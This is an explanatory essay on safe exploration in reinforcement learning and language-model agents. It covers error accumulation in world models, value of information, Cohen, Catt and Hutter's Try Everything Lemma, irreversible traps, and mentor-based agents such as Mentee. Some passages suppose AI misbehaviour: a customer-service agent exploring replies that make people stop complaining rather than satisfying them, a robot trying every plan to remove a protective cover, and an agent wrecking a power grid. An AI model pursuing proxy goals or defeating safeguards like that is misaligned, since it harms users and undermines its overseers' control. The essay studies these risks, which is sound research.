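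A planner might evaluate 100 shortcuts, all dangerous and all faster than any safe route. If its predictive model detects the danger in each shortcut 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it misses the danger in at least one. The planner will then choose that shortcut because it appears both fast and safe. A model that makes a tenth as many errors lowers the chance to about 10%, but if a more powerful planner evaluates 1,000 such shortcuts with the better model, the chance is 63% again. The exact figures would differ in practice because similar plans tend to produce similar errors, so real errors are seldom independent. But more searching can still cancel out the safety gained from better prediction.

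Reddy and colleagues saw a related problem in reward models. Models trained only on real movements wrongly predicted that going past the goal towards the trap was good, and agents that followed them often crashed. ReQueST uses the same search to find the behaviour that the reward model rates most highly, then shows it to the user, who can correct any mistakes before the agent acts on them.

SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty is another defence, as is Vignola and colleagues' rule that a policy must pass in every sampled world. These defences work to the extent that an agent's uncertainty is high where its predictions are bad. Models that learn from the same data often make the same errors, so they may all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. If their errors were independent, five models that each missed 1% of dangers would all miss the same danger only once in ten billion cases.

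### How small errors add up

Errors also accumulate over the length of a plan. If a model is slightly wrong about the first step, it predicts the second from a slightly wrong starting point, and so on. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, gives an upper bound on the resulting prediction error.

Suppose the model's predicted probabilities can be wrong by at most *e* in a single step, and the plan has *H* steps (its horizon). After two steps the predictions can be wrong by at most 2*e*, and after *H* steps by at most *He*. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted total cost is at most about *e* + 2*e* + … + *He*, or roughly *eH*²/2, which is of order *eH*².

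With *e* = 0.001 and a plan of 10 steps, *eH*² is 0.1. Suppose a more capable agent has a model ten times as accurate, with *e* = 0.0001, and uses it to make plans of 100 steps. The bound is then 1, ten times as large. Each plan also covers ten times as many steps, so the bound per step is unchanged, and the longer plans have cancelled out the improvement in accuracy. To keep the bound on each 100-step plan at 0.1, the model would have to be a hundred times as accurate as the first one.

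This bound covers the worst case, in which every error pushes the prediction in the same direction and the agent carries out the whole plan without checking its surroundings. In practice, errors often cancel out, and most agents check their surroundings and plan again, after 50 steps in the apple experiment and after every action in SafeDreamer's planning version. Planning again corrects a mistake only if the agent can still recover from it. The worst case can also be worse than *H*² implies. Vignola and colleagues assume a convenient kind of random noise, and they note that under a weaker assumption the amount of data their proof requires could grow exponentially with the horizon.

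Short plans keep these errors small, but they don't account for dangers further ahead. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its world model, so its predictions were perfect, and planned 15 steps ahead. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. They attribute this to the planner having no estimate of the costs beyond those 15 steps. SafeDreamer learns such an estimate from experience, but the estimate can be slightly above zero even in a completely safe position. With a cost limit of zero, the planner might then reject every plan, so Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 for tasks with camera images.

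## From random to deliberate exploration

A better world model lowers the chance that an exploratory action goes badly wrong. Capability also changes how many exploratory actions an agent takes and what kind. A simple learner explores by acting at random, while a more capable one can work out which unknowns matter for its task and investigate those.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it chooses. An agent should explore only when this gain outweighs the downsides of exploring, including any harm that might result.

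For example, suppose a software agent has to move a company's files to a new server. The old script takes 10 hours. A new script takes either 4 hours or 20, and the agent considers both equally likely. The new script averages 12 hours, so without more information the agent should use the old one. If the agent tested the new script first, it could then use the faster script, which would take 4 hours or 10, an average of 7. Knowing the new script's speed would save an average of 3 hours, so a one-hour test is worth running.

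Now suppose the agent has read other users' reports and thinks there is a 90% chance that the new script is slow. With a test, it could expect to finish in 9.4 hours instead of 10. The information is worth only 0.6 hours, so the agent should skip the test and rely on the reports instead.

If the agent has 20 such moves to make, however, the same information is worth 12 hours and the test is worthwhile again. As with the warehouse robot's stacking trials, the test can be worthwhile even if it might do serious damage. A 1% chance of corrupting the files and causing 1,000 hours of repair work adds only 10 hours of expected repair time.

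### When a rational agent stops exploring

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which a Bayesian agent, one that updates its probabilities as evidence arrives, first explores and then gives up. The agent has two actions. The familiar action always earns ½. The unknown action earns either 0 forever, or 0 until some starting time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the unknown action earning 0 forever and ¼ to it earning 1 from the first step, and spreads the remaining ¼ over later starting times. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and Cohen and colleagues scale the totals so that earning 1 at every step is worth 1.

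An agent that never tries the unknown action gets 0.5. If it tries the action at the first step, there is a ¼ chance that it earns 1 from then on. Otherwise it earns nothing for one step and goes back to the familiar action, which is worth 0.9 × ½ = 0.45. The total is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore.

Suppose instead that the agent tries the unknown action at step 100 and earns nothing. This rules out every starting time up to step 100. The later starting times had a combined probability of only 1/204 to begin with, so the agent now gives them 1/103 and gives "forever" 102/103. Even if another trial were certain to succeed whenever the action pays eventually, it would be worth at most

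102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455.

That is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. With these rewards, a single trial is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 9%. If each step of delay reduced a reward by 1% instead of 10%, a chance of about 1% would be enough. So an agent that gives more weight to the distant future has more reason to explore.

The agent may be wrong to stop exploring. If the unknown action starts to give reward at step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues still consider stopping reasonable, because they prove that an agent that keeps trying everything in a dangerous world ends up destroyed or incapacitated. As a child, one of them wondered whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, although it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

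Better knowledge can reduce exploration, so a more capable agent should need fewer trials to finish a given task if its confidence is justified. An agent that is confident but wrong also stops exploring and may never discover its mistake.

### Exploring and exploiting in one policy

One safety advantage of random exploration is that engineers can analyse it separately from the agent's ordinary policy. Suppose that policy is safe, and the training algorithm replaces one action in twenty with a random one. Random actions have no aim, so engineers can estimate the harm they do by running thousands of them in a test copy of the environment. If the random actions rarely cause serious harm, the exploration is safe on average.

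This is a weaker standard than never having an accident, but engineers can at least calculate the risk.

When an agent learns how to explore, a single policy both explores and performs the task, so engineers can no longer check the policy without its exploration and assess the exploration separately. Deliberate exploration also reaches states that random actions almost never reach. A program that types random characters into a terminal will hardly ever produce a working command, but an agent that needs to know whether a password still works will try to log in. The same agent could try the password on a test server first, so deliberate exploration can be either safer or more dangerous than random exploration.

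Another difficulty is that an agent explores to serve the goal it has, which may not be the goal its designers intended. Suppose a customer-service agent has learned to close as many complaints as possible, although its designers wanted satisfied customers. It might try different replies to see which ones make people stop writing. It would have no reason to find out whether those people were satisfied, so better exploration would make it more effective at the wrong goal.

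This is arguably a different problem from accidental mistakes. It also arises mainly in within-episode exploration, because the variation added by a training algorithm is meant to increase the designers' reward, whatever the policy's own goal.

Another objection is that an agent could be uncertain about its goal as well as about the world. Information about what its designers want would then be valuable to it, and the customer-service agent would have a reason to ask people whether they were satisfied. In theory, an agent that had the right uncertainty and weighed information correctly would need no extra limits on its exploration. But it is unclear how designers could choose the right range of possible goals, build such an agent, or check that they had succeeded.

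### How well current agents weigh information

Language-model agents often misjudge what is worth finding out. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidate proteins and a budget of 60 noisy measurements. At each turn, a model could test something new or re-test a candidate that had looked good. Two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements on re-tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 94%, DeepSeek V3.1 91%, Claude Opus 4.7 75%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%. All five models chose a worse final candidate than either script did.

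The models that re-tested most seem to have run out of ideas. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten untried candidates, they re-tested much less, whereas a running summary of earlier results made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite fault of re-testing too little, and more thinking did not fix it. It sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before a single round, yet in 78% of its campaigns it had measured its final choice only once. These results are about judgement rather than safety, because the models had no tools and a wasted measurement did no harm.

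Some agents settle on an option too early. In an experiment from *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 chances to delegate work to one of two other agents, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, the language models tended to pick one agent in the first few rounds and stay with it, and it was often the worse one.

Other agents find useful information but ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, another test environment, they saw it in over 90% of attempts and used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer attributes this to a lack of curiosity about unexpected information, although some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like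 cheating.

### More capable models and wider searches

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of how widely weaker and stronger models explore, in *Look Before You Leap*. They put agents into three simulated text environments without a task, told them to find out as much as possible, and allowed up to 100 steps. For each environment, they had listed facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as the locations of important objects, and they measured what share each agent found. They then gave each agent's notes to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and checked whether the notes helped it with real tasks.

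| Explorer | Share of facts found | Change in the small model's success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the comparison, found far more than the others, partly because it kept going for longer and partly because it used its steps better. In the science environment, Llama and Claude took about the same number of steps (97.5 and 97.8 on average), but Llama found 34% of the facts and Claude found 89%. Ye and colleagues had told the agents to explore, so the results measure how well the models can explore, not how much they would choose to during ordinary work.

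Training on tasks alone made the small models explore less. It raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on tasks from 23% to 74%, but cut the share of facts the model found from 28.5% to 18.8%. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests this happens because developers usually train agents to finish a task in as few interactions as possible. Copying people who already know what to do can have a similar effect. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 0.1% of the actions in human demonstrations for a simulated online shop were exploratory, such as going back or looking at the next page of results.

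So an agent can become better at its tasks while exploring less. But developers have a commercial reason to reverse this decline in exploration, because exploring more can improve performance. When Ye and colleagues alternated training on tasks with training that rewarded exploration, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose further, from 74% to 77%.

Greater capability doesn't always make exploration more useful. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) tested two small models on five games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives the player neither the rules nor the goal. Each model could take one exploratory action before it made a plan. The 0.5-billion-parameter model solved two games, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved none. Without the exploratory action, the larger model solved one.

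Liew suggests that the larger model chose sensible-looking actions, while the smaller one chose more varied ones and sometimes won by luck. He says he formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and that in one game the smaller model may simply have favoured the winning button. The result also rests on only five games, and Liew found that a single blind action could win ten of the benchmark's 25 public games. This is weak evidence about capability, but it shows how well-informed guesses can miss something that random ones find.

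### Harder tasks

Guan and colleagues' main experiment shows how exploration can depend on the difficulty of a task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explore and tested it on 198 tasks in the simulated shop. They scored exploration from 0 to 1 according to how much information the agent gathered beyond what the task required:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Exploration score | Average steps |
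|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 0.16 | 4.95 |
| Medium | 74 | 0.20 | 5.41 |
| Hard | 44 | 0.35 | 6.20 |

A comparison agent without this training took about four steps at every level and hardly explored. On the hard tasks, its average reward was 0.23, compared with 0.45 for the exploring agent.

Much of the increase came from searches that went badly. The exploring agent's score averaged 0.13 on the seven hard tasks it solved completely and 0.47 on the 26 where it earned less than half the possible reward. On easy tasks, it earned a reward of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the comparison agent. But Guan and colleagues defined easy tasks as those where the comparison agent earned full reward, so the exploring agent could not have outperformed it.

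None of these experiments varied an agent's capability while holding constant both the task and what the agent achieved. The main reason to expect fewer trials on a fixed task is therefore that new information is less valuable to an agent that already knows more. The total amount of exploration also depends on what work operators give the more capable agent. Suppose a new agent needs four exploratory actions for a job that took its predecessor ten. If it gets the same jobs, it will explore 60% less. If it gets an equal number of harder jobs that each require fifteen exploratory actions, it will explore 50% more, and the stakes may also be higher.

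## What prediction cannot settle when mistakes are irreversible

Suppose an agent finds an unmarked button. In one world, pressing it gives the agent a reward of 1 at every later step. In another, pressing it destroys the agent, which then earns nothing. If the agent leaves the button alone, it earns ½ at every step in either world. The two worlds look the same until the agent presses the button.

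The agent can't work out which world it is in by reasoning better. Evidence changes a rational agent's beliefs only if it is more likely in one world than in the other, and here everything the agent can observe before pressing is equally likely in both. If it starts by giving each world a probability of ½, it will still do so however long it observes. It can work out that pressing is worthwhile only if the prize is more likely than not, but it can't check that probability without pressing.

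*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a close variant of this example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing shows which is which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no learning algorithm can do well in both. In the first world, action *a* earns 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second world, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped.

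The agent's first choice determines its total score. Over 1,000 steps, an algorithm that starts with *a* 70% of the time loses an average of 300 points in the first world and 700 in the second. One that chooses at random loses an average of 500 in each, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller average loss in both.

Kosoy concludes that an agent can't overcome this problem without prior knowledge of its environment. For any task that people can do, somebody already has that knowledge, so the difficulty is getting it to the agent. A warning label would let the agent tell the two button worlds apart, and so would a report from someone who had pressed a similar button. A capable agent that has read many such reports will therefore meet fewer pairs of worlds that it can't tell apart. The example fully applies only to dangers that nobody has met and that don't resemble anything known.

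An agent that relies on its own record can also become too confident. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that when a Bayesian agent survives a risk of death, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Suppose a machine is either harmless or has a 10% chance of destroying a robot at each use, and the robot considers both equally likely. After surviving 20 uses, the robot will be 89% sure that the machine is harmless. This inference is correct given the robot's own history, but if the machine is dangerous, about 12 robots in every 100 will survive 20 uses, and each will be 89% sure that it is harmless. A robot that knew the other 88 had been destroyed would not make this mistake.

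### Optimal in every computable world

The earlier example of an agent that gives up exploring comes from Cohen, Catt and Hutter's paper on curiosity and the cat. The paper also extends the problem to agents that learn over an unlimited time. Its main theorem is about asymptotic optimality, a guarantee that an agent will eventually act as well as it can. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) introduced a strong and a weak version of this guarantee.

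Both versions use the value of a policy, which is the reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less and a maximum of 1, as in the earlier example. Let *V*ₜ be the value of the agent's own policy at step *t*, and *V*\*ₜ the value of the best possible policy from the same position. With probability 1:

- **Strong asymptotic optimality** means that the gap *V*\*ₜ − *V*ₜ shrinks to zero.
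- **Weak asymptotic optimality** means that the average of this gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

With two slot machines, for example, a strongly optimal agent's chance of choosing the worse machine must approach zero over time. A weakly optimal agent can keep returning to the worse machine forever, as long as the fraction of its plays spent there approaches zero. Both guarantees must hold in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour, including its probabilities, a computer program could calculate.

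Asymptotic optimality is lenient in one respect. It depends on the gap between the agent's performance and that of the best policy from its present position. Once an agent is in a trap, nothing it does makes any difference, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell would count as a success. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, also warns against relying on asymptotic optimality as a measure in worlds with traps. Low regret is a stricter standard because it compares the agent's performance with what it could have achieved from the start.

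### Why such an agent tries everything

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why a guarantee of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might hide a large reward. Cohen and colleagues later proved a general version of this result, the Try Everything Lemma.

The lemma needs one condition, the No Heaven Assumption, which is that no course of action in the real world brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, as near-maximal reward forever would. Without it, an agent might find something so good that nothing else could be better, and it could safely stop exploring.

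Now imagine a robot that passes an exposed cable every day, forever. Touching the cable takes one step, earns nothing, and has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The lemma shows that a strongly optimal robot can't stop touching it:

1. Suppose the robot touches the cable three times, survives, and never touches it again.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth touch, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
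3. The robot never makes a fourth touch, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the best policy whenever the robot passes the cable is to touch it, which has a value of 1. The value of the robot's own policy stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven Assumption.
5. The gap therefore never shrinks to zero in the second world, so the robot isn't strongly optimal there. But the second world is computable, since it is the real world with a counter added, and the guarantee was supposed to cover every computable world.

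The same contradiction follows if the robot stops after a million touches. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of any fixed length by adding one step at a time, so the robot must carry out every such plan again and again. For a weakly optimal agent, the lemma covers only situations that keep making up a positive share of the agent's time.

Being almost certain that the cable hides no prize doesn't help the robot, because the guarantee covers every computable world, including the very unlikely ones. Thompson sampling is one method that achieves weak asymptotic optimality. The agent picks a world at random according to how likely it thinks each one is, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. If some of those worlds have a prize behind the cable, the agent will eventually pick one and go to look.

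### From trying everything to destruction

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible if a recognisable situation recurs forever and, each time, the same plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. Otherwise, the event is inaccessible. For the robot, the situation is passing the cable, the plan is touching it, and ε is 1%.

The chance of surviving *n* touches is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that is about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand touches, and it approaches zero as the touches continue. The theorem follows: with probability 1, either the robot is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible, for example because somebody covers the cable or the robot loses its arm.

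Cohen and colleagues call an advanced agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself, because it must have lost a great deal of ability. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had any way to destroy itself. Their proof applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction, so if an agent of the kind they study ran a power grid and always had some way to wreck it permanently, it would eventually do so.

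Covering the cable works only if the robot can't remove the cover. The robot will also try every plan for taking it off. If one of those plans has at least a small fixed chance of working each time, the theorem applies to removing the cover too.

### Will the difficulty fade as AI advances?

Cohen and colleagues think that the problem of safe exploration is "fundamental and won't go away so easily" because their result holds in general environments. If it held only for simple environments with a finite number of states, they write, one could expect the difficulty to disappear in practice as AI advances, like the problem of self-driving car crashes.

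The theorem supports this only for agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. The paper also says that its results apply to any agent that cannot rule out any computable world in advance, which is too broad. AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent, considers every computable world possible, but it isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, like the Bayesian agent in the earlier example.

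The theorem also sets no deadline. The lemma requires infinitely many touches, but they can become increasingly rare. If the robot touched the cable after 10 seconds, 100 seconds, 1,000 seconds and so on, the tenth touch would come after more than 300 years, and the robot would still have about a 90% chance of surviving it. An agent with many ways to destroy itself would be in more danger, but we can't tell from the theorem how much more. No one could run an asymptotically optimal agent exactly, because *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no such agent can be computable, even when all the possible worlds are deterministic.

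Making agents more capable doesn't obviously bring them closer to meeting this guarantee. Developers want an agent that does well in limited time on the tasks it actually faces. A robot that touches live cables in case one brings endless reward does badly by that standard. Ye and colleagues' small models even explored less after training on tasks.

Some approaches do push agents towards risky exploration. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in broad classes of environments, which typically have a phase of random exploration, eventually enter every trap they encounter. This exploration mostly happens across episodes, and engineers can confine it to a simulator or turn it off. Silver and Sutton propose that agents look for behaviour beyond human knowledge, which is harder to confine because a simulator contains only what its makers know. Still, an agent can look for something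 better without needing to be certain of finding the best.

A commenter on *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a forum post announcing the paper, made a similar objection. The theorem is about agents that must do well in every possible universe, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know the laws won't change, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

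The objection makes the theorem less important in practice, but Cohen's reply is right about the button, because ruling out strange universes doesn't help an agent tell apart two ordinary worlds that look alike.

Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper that sets mistakes aside, agreed with part of the result but thought that some exploration could still be safe. An agent with a good model can look for areas where it is uncertain about the outcome but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. His example was trying new foods, which he may not like but is quite confident won't kill him. Better models should make more of this kind of exploration possible. But the agent's confidence has to be justified, and it can't safely test that confidence by trying the action, because a mistake could be permanent.

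### What replaces the guarantee

In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimal agents, which choose whatever has the highest expected reward given their beliefs. Cohen replied that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of starting beliefs. A Bayes-optimal agent explores as much as its starting beliefs justify, so if those beliefs are wrong about a trap, it may find out too late. Cohen's advice was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or another trusted party.

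An agent with good beliefs also has to be able to work out how to act on them. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* notes that when there are no traps, an algorithm can approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour in a manageable computing time, at least for small problems. With traps, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, because the agent has to plan its experiments around mistakes it can't correct. More computing power and better approximations should therefore help a capable agent use what it knows more safely.

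An agent can also aim to avoid disaster rather than find the best policy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an agent that considers a set of possible worlds and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. If the agent is pessimistic enough, with probability at least 1 − δ it never causes an event that has not happened before. Designers don't have to list the events they fear. The proof relies on an assumption about which worlds the agent considers. Pessimism also discourages exploration, so the agent depends on a mentor to try new things.

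An asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every event that stays accessible. An agent that avoids everything without a precedent is less dangerous because its designers asked for something different, not because it predicts better. Both agents are idealised.

### Traps that give a warning

Agents can learn about some traps without going near them. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies an agent that must never break a safety limit it doesn't know. Like Vignola and colleagues' method, Sridharan and Yoo's needs some prior knowledge, in this case a few actions known to be safe. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every hypothesis about the limit that it still considers possible, so more actions become available as measurements rule hypotheses out.

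For example, suppose a robot arm breaks if the strain on it exceeds 10 units, and each kilogram it lifts adds between 1 and 5 units. A load of 2 kg is safe in every case. The robot lifts 2 kg and measures a strain of 4, so each kilogram must add 2 units, and it can now lift up to 5 kg. It has learned where the limit is without coming close to breaking.

This works because strain rises steadily with the load. If the arm had a crack that gave way without warning at some load above 2 kg, no measurement at 2 kg would reveal it, and the robot would face the same problem it had with the button.

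Sridharan and Yoo measure how much earning reward conflicts with safely learning about the limit. They prove that if this conflict remains high on average, no safe algorithm can reduce its average loss per round to zero. Many of the difficulties disappear if the agent only has to respect the limit on average, but that is little use when a single violation cannot be undone.

Better prediction does help when safe actions are informative. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses the world model's uncertainty to bound how often SOOPER's cautious fallback policy has to take over.

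A robot that has to recover from its own mistakes may need to know about a trap in advance, because it can't always get out after falling in. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested learning algorithms in environments that became steadily less reversible. Some learned a policy for returning the robot to its starting point so that nobody had to reset it. These policies worked when mistakes were easy to undo, but failed where the robot's motors were too weak to get it out. All the algorithms designed to work without resets or to learn safely increasingly ended up in the trap, while ordinary algorithms with resets kept learning.

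One algorithm in the benchmark, MoReFree, plans with a learned world model. Its robot also fell into the trap while exploring, and more often as the hazard grew. Its final policy crossed the dangerous area at high speed and never got caught, but by the time its predictions were good enough to avoid the trap, it had already made irreversible mistakes.

### When nothing is familiar

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines what an agent can do when no safe experiment is available and nobody can help. In each case, the agent either follows a policy that works well in familiar situations or does nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. But similar cases give similar rewards, so the reward for acting can fall only at a limited rate as cases become less familiar.

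They prove that caution is necessary: if very unfamiliar cases are extreme enough, an agent that acts in its first case without considering how unfamiliar the case is can have an infinite expected loss. They also give a cautious algorithm that acts only in cases close enough to familiar ones and stops where its results show that acting does harm. If the mix of cases stays the same over time, the algorithm's average loss per case falls towards zero. But the bound on its loss grows exponentially with the number of ways cases can differ, so it guarantees little for agents in complicated surroundings.

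Caution stops being useful when every case is far from anything familiar. Suppose an agent faces 100 cases, all 100 units away from what it knows, and the reward for acting can fall by at most 1 per unit. Acting might earn 1 every time in one possible world and lose 99 every time in another. If the agent never acts, it may miss 100 points, and if it acts even once to find out, it may lose 99. Liaw and Plaut prove that as the number of cases and their distance grow together, every algorithm's average loss per case stays above some fixed amount in at least one of the two worlds. Doing nothing is safe, but the agent never learns what acting would have done, so it knows no more in the hundredth case than in the first.

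## Recognising unfamiliar situations and asking for help

An agent that can't tell whether an option is beneficial or harmful can ask a mentor who knows. To do this, it has to recognise that its situation is unfamiliar, stop, and let a reliable mentor decide. Greater capability should help an agent recognise unfamiliar situations, but it may also make the agent more capable than its mentor.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked its catastrophic actions. After about four hours, a program trained on those decisions took over the blocking. The program prevented every catastrophe when the danger was simple, but when it was more complex, the agent found cases that the program got wrong.

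Saunders and colleagues estimated that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour, partly because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the program needs 1,000 such examples to learn from, someone has to watch 10 million actions, which takes about 280 hours at ten actions a second.

### Mentee: deferring when there is something to learn

An agent needs less supervision if it can choose when to ask for it. Cohen and colleagues, who proved that an agent that keeps trying everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated, also designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. It works as follows:

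1. Mentee starts with a probability for every computable world and for each policy that its mentor might be following.
2. At each step, it estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor made the next *m* decisions, for *m* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is the expected information gain, measured in bits.
3. It turns these estimates into a probability of deferring. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer.
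4. If it defers, the mentor chooses the action, and Mentee learns about both the world and the mentor.
5. If it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward, given its beliefs, and learns about the world from the result.

The probability of deferring is

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) × min(1, η*V*ₘ,ₖ/*m*),

where *k* runs from 0 to *m* − 1, *V*ₘ,ₖ is the information that Mentee expected *k* steps ago to gain from *m* steps of mentoring, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The weights add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to learn 4 bits from the next step alone, the one-step term contributes ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, and longer spells of mentoring add to that. Including estimates from recent steps makes Mentee likely to stay with the mentor long enough to learn things that take several steps to show.

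Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents that discount the future in the usual way. With probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring approaches zero, and its policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite. If its chance of deferring kept returning to 1%, for example, it would go on learning forever and gain more information than that uncertainty allows. The second holds because once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately how well the mentor would do, and it would change its own policy if that policy were doing worse.

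They tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points a step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of its steps.

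The mentor makes Mentee safe only while it explores. When Mentee acts on its own, a wrong belief can still lead it into a trap, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mentee decides whether to defer based on how much it expects to learn from following the mentor. It could therefore be certain about the mentor's usual routes but wrong about a shortcut the mentor never takes. An agent already in a trap can also satisfy the second guarantee, just as it can satisfy asymptotic optimality. A more capable agent might start with better beliefs and defer less, but it would also find more shortcuts the mentor never takes.

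### What asking for help can guarantee

No real agent can keep track of every computable world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead relies on similarity between situations. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. A low average risk is not enough, because small risks add up over many steps, as they did for the delivery robot on its direct route.

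Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, which they call local generalisation. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a situation at distance *D*, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step falls by at most *L* × *D*, where *L* is a fixed number.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although its mentor never would. Suppose an agent faces a million situations, spread evenly over 10,000 types. Each type has one safe action and one risky one, and an answer about one type reveals nothing about the others. The risky action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 90% of situations and will guess wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong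 guess is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but with so many, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. For example, a driver might always brake when the gap ahead is shorter than some fixed length. The agent doesn't have to ask about every gap, because each answer narrows down that length. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that asks at random moments and puts less weight on candidate rules that disagree with the mentor. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The agent rarely makes mistakes because it learns the rule, and each mistake carries little risk because it asks about unfamiliar situations. As the number of steps grows, both the total risk the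 agent adds beyond the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet later. These agents are never reset, and they have to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Regret here is the gap between the agent's reward and that of a mentor who starts in the same place but chooses their own actions, so an agent that reaches "Hell" while its mentor reaches "Heaven" has very high regret. The proof splits regret into a part from being in worse situations than the mentor and a part from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in those situations. An algorithm that is good enough at avoiding catastrophe keeps both parts small.

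If situations can differ in *n* ways, regret and the number of questions over *T* steps both grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constants, which can be large, this bound allows the agent to ask on the following share of steps:

| Ways in which situations differ (*n*) | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
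| 100 | 93% | 90% |

An agent in complicated surroundings could therefore need help almost constantly and still be within the bound. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent some initial data would significantly improve these figures, because it would no longer have to learn everything by asking. A capable agent that has absorbed much human knowledge should benefit in the same way.

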